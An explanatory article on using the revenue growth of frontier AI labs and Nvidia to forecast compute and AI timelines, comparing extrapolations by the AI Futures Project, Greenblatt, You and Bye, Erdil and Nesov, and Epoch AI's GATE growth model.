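# Forecasting AI Compute and Capability from the Revenue of Frontier Labs

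## How revenue is linked to compute and capability

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The two most relevant here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies' revenue has grown several-fold each year since 2023, and by August 2026 their combined revenue was running at about $105 billion a year. They spend much of it on compute, the computing power used to build new models and run finished ones for customers. Some forecasters therefore use revenue, and the investment it attracts, to estimate how much compute the labs will have in later years and how capable their models will be. These estimates inform timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability.

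Labs pay for compute with revenue and with money from investors and lenders. They use part of that compute for research, which, together with better algorithms, yields more capable models. Customers pay more for those models, and the labs use the proceeds to buy more compute. You and Bye (2026), analysts at the research group Epoch AI, describe this as a compute feedback loop in *An update on AI’s most important number*. They also treat revenue growth as evidence that AI has become more useful than it was some months earlier, regardless of how the labs spend the money.

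### Revenue, investment and commitments

Labs usually report revenue as a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure. In the filings for its stock market listing, Anthropic calculates its run rate from what customers paid for usage over the latest 28 days and for subscriptions over one month. The result was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic booked $17 billion in revenue for the quarter ending September 30, or $68 billion annualized, and only $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. This gap is normal for a company growing so fast, because the run rate reflects the latest and largest month, but revenue may not continue at that rate. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only its own share of the sale while Anthropic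 books the full price, so a combined total for the two labs mixes two accounting methods.

Revenue has not covered all of the labs' spending. As of December 2025, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection was that it would lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI took these figures from reporting by The Information. They imply costs of about $9.7 billion, more than twice revenue. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports from the amended prospectus that operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were $17.5 billion, only slightly more than revenue. But current costs are a small part of what the labs plan to spend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the planned buildouts of the largest labs at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits.

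Building a data center requires capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data center drawing one gigawatt of electric power costs $38 billion in capex up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate. Labs have mostly rented such capacity from the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest data centers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected AI capex for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Part of that sum goes to leases and power contracts for capacity that will open later, so some of the 2026 capex will not add compute that year.

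A purchase commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. Anthropic's commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in the autumn of 2026, nearly all for compute and its supporting infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The twelve-month amount roughly equals a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can pay it only if revenue keeps growing or outside funding covers the difference, and some contracts require payment even for capacity the company leaves idle. Commitments are therefore evidence of both the revenue a lab expects and the compute it may get.

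### What the money buys

Analysts measure compute in several units. They count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and often describe a data center's size by its electric power in gigawatts. For a fleet of mixed chips, they use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. When Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips sold worldwide totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A lab that rents its chips may own very few, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

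Research compute covers experiments and the training of models. Inference compute runs the finished models, mostly for customers, and can take up a great deal of capacity. *The finances of AI* gives one estimate that the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Anthropic's bill of nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 covers both uses, but only the research part goes directly into better models. If a lab spends $10 billion on compute in one year, half of it on research, and $40 billion the next year, 40% of it on research, its total compute spending quadruples while its research spending grows 3.2×, from $5 billion to $16 billion. Outsiders seldom see this split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of compute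 as one of three measurements that would let the public follow AI development.

Algorithms also matter, because a better training method gets the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a lab trains with four times the compute and uses a method that needs only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute rises twelvefold. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent increases in training compute and arrived at a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Later models by Tom Davidson and by Epoch AI kept this method and added the possibility that AI would automate part of AI research, which would shorten timelines.

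Effective compute is an input to capability. A common measure of capability itself is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. The evaluation organization METR maintains the best-known version, using tasks in software engineering and research. Long time horizons are hard to measure this way, and METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated task suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail.

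### Growth factors and the price of compute

A growth factor is the multiple by which a quantity grows in a year, so 3× means it triples. Anthropic's booked revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Growth compounds, so four such quarters would give a growth factor of more than 4.5×.

Charts of these quantities normally use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Steady 3× growth is then a straight line, and a slowdown appears as a bend, which would be hard to see on an ordinary chart of such fast growth. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualized figure close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It grew about 92×, or just under two powers of ten, in roughly three years. This averages 0.63 powers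 of ten a year, or about 4.3×, close to the 4× in the title. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3× a year.

To get from spending to compute one needs the price. The compute that a lab buys is the number of dollars it spends times the operations that each dollar buys, so the growth factors multiply:

growth in compute ≈ growth in spending × growth in chip price-performance

For the second term, forecasts have often used about 1.3× a year. That matches an older dataset of graphics chips in which Epoch AI found that operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For AI chips sold since the start of 2023, Epoch AI estimates a faster gain of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. Without adjusting for inflation, the gain is 45% a year, which is the better figure to compare with a lab's reported spending. Operations per dollar rose almost not at all until mid-2024,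 then nearly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market.

With spending growing 3× a year, compute grows 3.9× a year on the older price trend and about 4.4× on the newer one. Most of the growth on either trend comes from higher spending. If spending stayed flat, a lab's compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year.

The same multiplication works for the whole market. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, buyers spent about $38.5 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and $60.1 billion a year later, in constant dollars, an increase of 1.56×. Performance per dollar rose about 1.8× in that year, so the computing power sold rose by the product, 2.8×. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports a growth rate of about 2.5× a year since 2024.

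| Growth factor | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Quantity that has grown at about this rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 32 months | 8.8 years | Operations per dollar, older chip data | Epoch AI |
| 1.5× | 21 months | 5.7 years | Operations per dollar, AI chips sold since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 2.5 years | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | You |
| 3× | 8 months | 2.1 years | OpenAI's compute spending | You |
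| 4× | 6 months | 1.7 years | Anthropic's compute spending | You |

The labs' spending has thus grown faster than world supply. They can keep this up, though not indefinitely, by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They still have room to do so, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

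Prices can also distort estimates of compute based on spending. The price-performance series uses purchase prices and peak speeds, whereas a lab that rents compute pays market rental rates. Anthropic attributed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to compute bought on short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. In a quarter like that, a lab's spending rises faster than the amount of compute it buys.

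A lab's research compute is the product of its revenue, the ratio of its compute spending to revenue, the share of compute that goes to research, and the operations per dollar. Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to revenue was just under 0.6 in the third quarter of 2026. If its revenue tripled every year while its compute spending quadrupled, the ratio would rise by a third annually and pass 1 in less than two years. Every dollar from customers would then go to compute, and investors would have to cover all the other costs. Compute spending can therefore outgrow revenue for a while, but only if investors contribute more and more.

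### Where the chain can break

Revenue may stop multiplying. Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, when price cuts and discounts reduced it by roughly $600 million, as Nolan reported. According to You and Bye, revenue grows both because models improve and because existing models spread to more customers. Growth from spread alone slows after a few years. For the feedback loop between revenue, compute and capability to continue at its recent speed, each stronger generation of models has to meet demand that the previous one could not.

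Money may also never turn into compute, or may do so only after a delay. Epoch AI estimated almost no delay for renting chips and about half a year for buying them. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build, and a new $300 billion cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Larger investments take longer to produce compute, so a jump in revenue now may add little to the compute available next year. Even compute that arrives on time may be used to serve customers rather than for research.

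The step from compute to capability is the hardest to test. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They combine this with a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and derive that growth in time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. A slowdown in compute would then slow capability growth in two ways, through smaller training runs and through slower discovery of better algorithms. This result depends heavily on the model's assumption about algorithmic progress, because six years of growth in both compute and time horizon can't show how much of one was due to the other. The assumption also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. If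 that is possible, capability could accelerate without growth in revenue or compute.

There are four competing views of these links. The most ambitious is that a few more years of revenue growth at the recent pace would mean AI that transforms the whole economy. A second is that growth in revenue and compute will slow, which would lengthen timelines. A third is that revenue adds little to direct measurements of what models can do. The fourth is that investment has outrun demand, as it did in earlier technology booms, which would make current spending a poor guide to future compute.

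## The view that revenue growth points to transformative AI within years

If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic keeps multiplying at its recent pace, it will equal the output of today's world economy in the early 2030s. To earn that much, the labs would have to sell most of the work that people now do for pay, not just chatbots and coding tools. AI that could do that work would be transformative, a term forecasters use for AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Few people who make this calculation believe the date it gives. They use it to argue that either growth will slow greatly within several years or AI will reshape the economy.

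This view is appealing partly because revenue is hard to game. A lab can raise a benchmark score by training its model on similar problems, without making the model more useful at work. Customers who keep paying for a model presumably get something from it. According to You and Bye, customers were paying almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models in August 2026. Discounts and accounting choices can inflate the figures somewhat, but they can't explain a fiftyfold rise since the start of 2024.

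Revenue also has a natural end point, the size of the world economy, which is about $100 trillion a year. Most measures of AI lack one. For example, nobody knows how long a time horizon a model needs before it can replace a programmer, and the AI Futures Project is unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### Three extrapolations

All the calculations use one formula:

years to threshold = log(threshold ÷ current revenue) ÷ log(growth factor)

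In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated from about $20 billion of frontier lab revenue, growing 4.1× a year. At that pace, revenue would grow 5,000-fold to $100 trillion in six years, around the end of 2031. The forecasters conceded that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually leveled off, but they still gave the method some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

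Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made his calculation earlier in 2025, in reply to Ege Erdil's extrapolation of Nvidia's revenue. He chose a much lower threshold, the point at which AI accounts for 20% of US GDP, or about $6 trillion a year. AI companies capture only part of the value their products create, so he assumed that each dollar of their revenue corresponds to ten dollars of GDP, which means $600 billion of US revenue would be enough. He took worldwide revenue of $20 billion for 2025, assigned half of it to the United States and assumed it would triple every year. At that rate, revenue grows from $10 billion to $600 billion in just under four years, reaching the threshold in early or mid-2029. Most of the increase would come in the final year, when he estimated GDP would grow by around 10%.

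Greenblatt doesn't much like the method, and he gave only about a 35% chance that revenue would keep growing at least this fast until it reached the threshold before 2030. Growth could slow if capabilities stall, investment falls short, or chip factories run out of capacity, which he expected to happen around 2029 on this path. Past growth might also have come from a few industries with limited demand. He thought growth could also speed up, for instance if AI systems helped customers adopt them.

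The multiplier of ten is the least certain number in Greenblatt's calculation. He allowed that it might be three or five, which would lengthen his timeline by up to about a year, and it could be lower still if AI mostly displaces other companies' sales. If half of the labs' $105 billion run rate in August 2026 came from the United States, a multiplier of ten would mean that AI was already adding about $525 billion a year to US output, nearly 2% of GDP. Economists can look for an effect of that size now, although GDP statistics may not capture the value well, which Greenblatt gives as one reason to use a lower multiplier.

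The most recent of the three calculations is by You and Bye. They wrote that if revenue keeps tripling every year, frontier AI would grow to the size of the world economy in about six years, though they called this reasoning very naive. They use it as a countdown, in which another tripling by August 2027 would mean "one down, five left to go". At the same rate, the leading labs would match the largest technology companies in one to two years, and in less than four years their revenue would equal the amount the world economy now grows each year.

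The table starts from the two labs' combined revenue of $105 billion in August 2026 and shows how many years it would take to reach three thresholds. The lowest is $1.2 trillion, which is Greenblatt's threshold doubled to cover the whole world. The middle is $10 trillion, a scale at which You and Bye expect a new industry to have dramatic effects.

| Annual revenue | At 4.1× | At 3× | At 2× | At 1.5× |
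|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| $10 trillion | 3.2 years | 4.1 years | 6.6 years | 11.2 years |
| $100 trillion | 4.9 years | 6.2 years | 9.9 years | 16.9 years |

At 3×, revenue reaches $100 trillion in late 2032. At 2× it does so in 2036, and at 1.5× in 2043.

The projected end date depends little on the starting revenue and somewhat more on the threshold. Revenue in August 2026 was about twice what the AI Futures Project's December trend implied for that month, which brings the date forward by only six months. Using the world's wage bill, about $50 trillion, as the threshold instead of the world economy brings it forward by less than eight months if revenue triples each year, but moving from $100 trillion to Greenblatt's threshold brings it forward by four years.

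The growth rate has the largest effect on when revenue reaches $100 trillion. Lowering it from 3× to 2× a year delays that date by almost four years, and lowering it from 2× to 1.5× delays it by another seven. Even these figures assume a constant growth rate. You and Bye say that a maturing technology company's annual growth usually slows from 3× to 2×, then to 50%, then to 20–30%. If the labs grew at each of the first three rates for one year, their revenue would reach about $950 billion in 2029. At 25% a year, they would then need another two decades to reach $100 trillion.

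The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a benchmark trend will continue for about as long as it has already run. The labs' rapid revenue growth had run for about three and a half years by August 2026. If revenue kept growing 3× a year for another three and a half years, it would reach roughly $5 trillion in early 2030, far beyond Greenblatt's threshold but only a twentieth of the world economy. The rule is crude, but it suggests that the lower thresholds deserve more confidence than the highest one.

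A forecaster can also choose a threshold unrelated to GDP. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project used revenue as one of three ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it for coding. The forecasters related the leading lab's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points. They then guessed how much revenue the lab will have when it first has an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing 10× a year, but their median estimate for current growth was 5–7× a year because they expected a slowdown soon.

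This method gave a date close to those from two other methods, one based on time horizons and the other on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same few people guessed the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views.

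### Why growth might not slow

Over short periods, extrapolating revenue trends has been more accurate than expecting growth to slow. Early in 2026 Epoch AI projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in revenue by the middle of the year if recent trends held, while both companies reportedly expected slower growth than the trends implied. By the end of July Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion, against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's accounting makes its lead look larger than it is, and success over several months is weak evidence that extrapolation will work over six years. The result still favors extrapolation, because the companies that expected slower growth had every reason to know their own business.

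The AI Futures Project had also said in advance that revenue growth of 4× or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of 2× or less would be evidence for longer ones. Combined revenue had risen 3.5× by August, close to the 4× threshold with four months left. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of faster progress on time horizons, though the update also cited Anthropic's revenue.

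Those who expect growth to last argue that AI differs from earlier products because it keeps getting better at more kinds of work. Adoption of a new product normally follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then slowing again as the market fills. Greenblatt expects this pattern to apply less to AI because he attributes most of the revenue growth to better technology.

You and Bye raise the possibility that each large step in capability starts a new S-curve on top of the last. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised that to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to 3×. Growth accelerated again across the two labs when coding agents became much more useful around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Further steps might be agents that can carry out large projects or do most office work. If few such steps remain, the surge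 of 2026 could be the last big one, and past revenue can't show how many remain.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a bolder case in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Dario Amodei*. He described fast exponential growth in what models can do and, somewhat behind it, in their spread through the economy. Large companies take months longer than startups to adopt the same tool because lawyers and security staff must clear it, but they still adopt it much faster than they usually adopt new technology. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years. Amodei said this could not go on forever because "the GDP is only so large", and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026, but he found it hard to imagine that AI revenue would not reach the trillions before 2030.

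Amodei has an interest in this view, so his purchases of compute are better evidence than his statements of how far he trusts the trend. A lab has to order data centers a year or two before it uses them. If Anthropic bought compute on the assumption of $1 trillion in revenue and then earned $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. He therefore bought less compute than 10× growth would require and accepted that Anthropic might not be able to meet demand. This caution is sensible, but it also makes the trend less likely to continue, since a lab can't sell output it lacks the compute to produce.

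### Reinvestment in the GATE model

An economy can build more machines when it gets richer, but it can't quickly produce more workers. If AI can do the work of people, this limit weakens. Part of the extra output can pay for chips, the chips can run more AI workers, and those workers can produce more output. Epoch AI turned this argument into a mathematical model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025).

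GATE contains no companies and no revenue. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI hardware, research on hardware, research on software, and ordinary capital such as buildings, so as to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. Research makes software more efficient according to

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

where S is software efficiency, R is research spending, and θ, φ and λ are constants. When φ is positive, each further improvement is harder to find. Hardware efficiency, H, follows an equation of the same form. Both kinds of progress slow as they approach physical or theoretical limits.

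The stock of effective compute, C, then changes by

change in C = C × (growth rate of S) − δ × C + I × H × S

Here I is investment in new hardware, and δ is the rate at which old hardware wears out or becomes obsolete, about 30% a year. Better software improves every chip already in use, but better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips. The model also assumes that the cost of adding compute rises more than quadratically with the pace of expansion, to reflect bottlenecks in chip production.

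Some of this compute trains models and the rest runs them. As the largest training run grows, the share of tasks that AI can perform rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. Output depends on the work done on every task:

Y = A × [∫ (Lᵢ + Nᵢ)^ρ di]^((1−α−μ)/ρ) × K^α × F^μ

Lᵢ is the number of people working on task i, and Nᵢ is the number of "digital workers" on it, which is zero for tasks that AI can't yet do. K is ordinary capital, F is land and natural resources, and A is the general level of technology, which GATE holds fixed. The exponents α and μ set how strongly output responds to K and F.

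The parameter ρ is negative, so tasks depend on one another and the unautomated ones limit the gains from automating the rest. At the default value of −0.65, even unlimited digital workers on 30% of tasks could raise the economy's total labor input only about 2.5-fold, assuming all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The limit is almost sixfold with 50% of tasks automated and about 345-fold with 90%. Partial automation therefore can't raise output indefinitely, but it can produce some years of very fast growth as the economy approaches that limit.

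*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the default simulation of Epoch AI's GATE model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, which economists call explosive, requires AI to be able to do roughly 50–70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic in three ways at once: developers captured less of the value of their research, investors were unsure how far automation could go, and workers could not change tasks. The simulated economy still grew 12% a year at 40% automation, and explosively around full automation. According to *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), the post that announced the model, the world can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades even when research pays off only modestly.

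These results support the claim that reinvestment could sustain very fast growth, but they are much weaker evidence about when that growth would happen. The default simulation has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI warns users not to treat the model's output as Epoch AI's forecasts. The planner in the model also spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Actual capital spending on AI was only approaching $1 trillion a year when Epoch AI later compared the labs' compute with the world's. Adding investor uncertainty and the lower returns to developers cuts the planner's spending to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending.

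Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main cause of this gap. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they allow that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. One difference between GATE and reality is that GATE's planner can draw on the whole world's output years before AI earns anything, whereas a lab has to get the money from customers, investors and lenders. A real feedback loop would therefore start more slowly than the simulated one.

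GATE also assumes that AI will keep becoming able to do new kinds of work, and revenue extrapolation depends most on this assumption. In the model, every task can be automated with enough effective compute, and software can replace people even in physical jobs that would in practice require robots. The option for investor uncertainty changes only the planner's beliefs. The planner may fear that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, but in the simulation automation always continues to 100%.

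## The view that growth will slow and timelines will lengthen

The extrapolations that end in the early 2030s assume constant growth for years. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, made a similar calculation and got a similar date, but rejected it because he expected growth to slow. His median forecast for when AI could do all the work that people can do remotely was about 20 years away, or roughly 2045, and he gave only about a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years.

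### From wages to a 20-year median

Erdil first asked which trend to extrapolate. No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, and extrapolating labor's share of the US economy would put that date a century or more away. He considered revenue the most reliable trend, and Nvidia's the best revenue to use. Nvidia reports its revenue publicly every quarter, and its customers include large technology companies and other data center owners as well as the labs.

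Erdil then used wages to estimate the revenue that would correspond to full automation of remote work. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, according to the economists Dingel and Neiman. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The US economy is a quarter of the world's, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. Most other countries have a smaller share of remote jobs, so he lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

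When Erdil wrote, Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $39.3 billion, or $157 billion annualized. He found that growth at a constant rate would take it to $20 trillion in seven to eight years, which implies an annual growth factor of 1.8× to 2×. But since early 2023 Nvidia's growth had looked more linear, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil thought was far too pessimistic.

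Erdil settled on a path between these two. He assumed that the growth rate would fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled, whereas under linear growth it would halve. He expected some slowdown because Nvidia's growth rate was already falling and because growth this fast usually slows as revenue rises, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

The $20 trillion threshold assumes that customers will pay about as much for AI labor as they now pay people. If AI labor is much cheaper, AI could do all remote work while generating far less revenue. Erdil expects AI to have little cost advantage at first, because its lead over people shrinks as tasks get harder. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks like those of OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research. The threshold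 also applies better to companies that sell AI labor than to Nvidia, which would receive only part of that revenue.

### The rule applied to lab revenue

Erdil applied his rule to Nvidia's revenue, but the same arithmetic works for the labs. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, every doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes T years, n doublings take

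years ≈ T × ((1/0.7)^n − 1) / (1/0.7 − 1)

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, $105 billion a year in August 2026, has to double 7.6 times to reach $20 trillion. At a starting pace of 3× a year, the first doubling takes about seven and a half months. Under the formula, revenue then reaches $20 trillion after about 20 years, in early 2047, compared with about 5 years at constant growth. The seventh doubling takes more than five years, with revenue growing 14% a year.

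The table shows how the result changes with the size of the slowdown. All rows start from $105 billion and 3× growth, and the last row assumes linear growth.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $1.2 trillion | Years to $10 trillion | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 26.2 | 44.4 |
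| 50% | 6.6 | 59.5 | 120 |

A multi-decade forecast needs a slowdown nearly as sharp as the 30% per doubling that Erdil chose by judgment. He wrote that his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because any slowdown would give timelines of multiple decades. In the table, however, the labs reach $20 trillion in seven years if growth falls by 10% per doubling, and in eleven if it falls by 20%. Nvidia's revenue in early 2025 gives the same pattern. The timeline is 7.5 years with constant growth, about 10 with a 10% fall, 16 with a 20% fall, and 28 with a 30% fall, which is longer than Erdil's own median.

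The threshold also matters much more when growth slows. If AI did remote work for a fifth of what people charge, full automation would correspond to $4 trillion in revenue. This lower threshold brings the date forward by a year and a half with constant 3× growth, but by 12 years under Erdil's rule, from 20 years away to 8.

The slowdown makes little difference to nearer milestones. Even under Erdil's rule, the labs reach $1.2 trillion, Greenblatt's threshold for the whole world, in the spring of 2030. Someone who accepts the rule should still expect the labs to be among the largest companies in history within several years.

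### Why Erdil expects no acceleration

A software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up its own development without more hardware, could offset the slowdown. Erdil doubts this will happen, for three reasons. A researcher's job is messier than writing code and reasoning about results, so automating it may be about as hard as automating remote work in general. Research also needs real-world data and compute for experiments, which extra AI researchers can't supply by thinking harder. And many of the best algorithmic improvements seem to work only at large scale, so they might stop if compute stopped growing.

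He concedes that these arguments "are not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, for at least a few months in the next decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster while the stock of compute no more than doubles.

Erdil does expect reinvested output to drive a broader feedback loop, as in the GATE model. He thinks this loop will start only after AI has automated a large part of the economy, so it can't make that automation happen sooner. This is his main disagreement with forecasters who have short timelines. If automating AI research alone is enough to start a strong feedback loop, the years of slowing growth in his forecast may never happen.

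He supports the 20-year figure with a separate estimate based on computing power. He assumes that AI will at first need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaces, and he estimates that one brain performs 10^15 operations per second. If chips keep improving at their usual rate, $10 trillion a year of spending would pay for about 10^26 operations per second in 20 years, around ten times the total for all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips supplied about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, or one two-thousandth of the total for all human brains.

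But this estimate isn't independent evidence for a slowdown. If the stock of AI chips grew 2.5× a year, about the recent growth rate for new chips, its compute would match that of all human brains in a little over 8 years and exceed it tenfold in 11. Compute would take 20 years to reach that level only if spending on it slowed, which is what Erdil is trying to show. The estimate of a single brain's compute is also very uncertain.

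### Nesov's funding limit

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He argued that the cost of the largest training systems can't keep rising at its recent pace past about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. The table shows his cost estimates, which count the whole data center as well as the chips.

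| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, used for GPT-4 | 7 × 10^18 | Not estimated |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | Not estimated | $770 billion |

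By these figures, the compute of the largest system grew about 3.55× a year from 2022 to 2026. From 2024 its cost grew 2.35× a year, and the rest of the growth came from better chips, whose compute per dollar grew about 1.4× a year. Nesov considered a $140 billion system in 2028 "borderline plausible". He thought a $770 billion system in 2030 probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then.

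Between 2022 and 2028, the largest training system would become about 2,000 times faster. If spending then leveled off and only better chips added compute, at 1.4× a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050. At Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49× a year for AI chips, it would take about 19 years.

Nesov also expected the extra compute to help less because natural text would run short. He estimated that a 2028 training run for one efficient type of model would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering.

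Readers of the post raised two objections to the size of the slowdown. One said Nvidia's profit margins might mostly disappear, which would make data centers 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that this would happen only once and would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Nvidia's gross margin was still about 75% in late 2026. Another reader started from chip production instead of dollars and estimated that compute would grow 1.56× a year after the slowdown, with 1.3× from making more chips and 1.2× from making better ones. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

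The reader who raised the point about margins also expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. Labs take time to learn how to use much larger training runs, and algorithmic research doesn't run into diminishing returns immediately.

### Nvidia's revenue since April 2025

Enough time has passed for a first check of Erdil's forecast. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia earned $115.8 billion, 2.9 times what it earned in the last quarter it had reported before he wrote. The table compares this with what his three paths imply for the same quarter, assuming that constant growth would take 7.5 years to reach $20 trillion.

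| Path from early 2025 | Revenue in the quarter ending October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Linear growth | $74 billion |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling | $110 billion |
| Constant growth | $122 billion |
| Actual | $115.8 billion |

The result rules out the linear trend. Nvidia's annualized revenue rose by $78 billion in the latest quarter, almost four times the steady increase that Erdil observed. But the result doesn't show whether revenue is growing at a constant rate or following his preferred path, because revenue has doubled only about one and a half times since he wrote and the two paths have barely diverged.

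The change in Nvidia's growth rate counts more clearly against Erdil. He had cited its fall as a reason to expect a longer slowdown, but it has since risen again. Nvidia (2026) reported that its revenue rose 65% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 and 73% in the final quarter of that year. In the quarter to October 2026, revenue was up 103% on a year earlier. Erdil's more general reason, that very fast growth rarely lasts, doesn't depend on these quarters.

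Nvidia now expects growth to slow, but less than Erdil's rule implies. In August 2026 it forecast 70% growth for the fiscal year ending in January 2028, and it raised the forecast to 75% in November, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Growth at a constant rate since early 2025 would mean about 91% for that year, and Erdil's rule would mean about 50%. Before the August forecast, financial analysts expected only 44%, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026).

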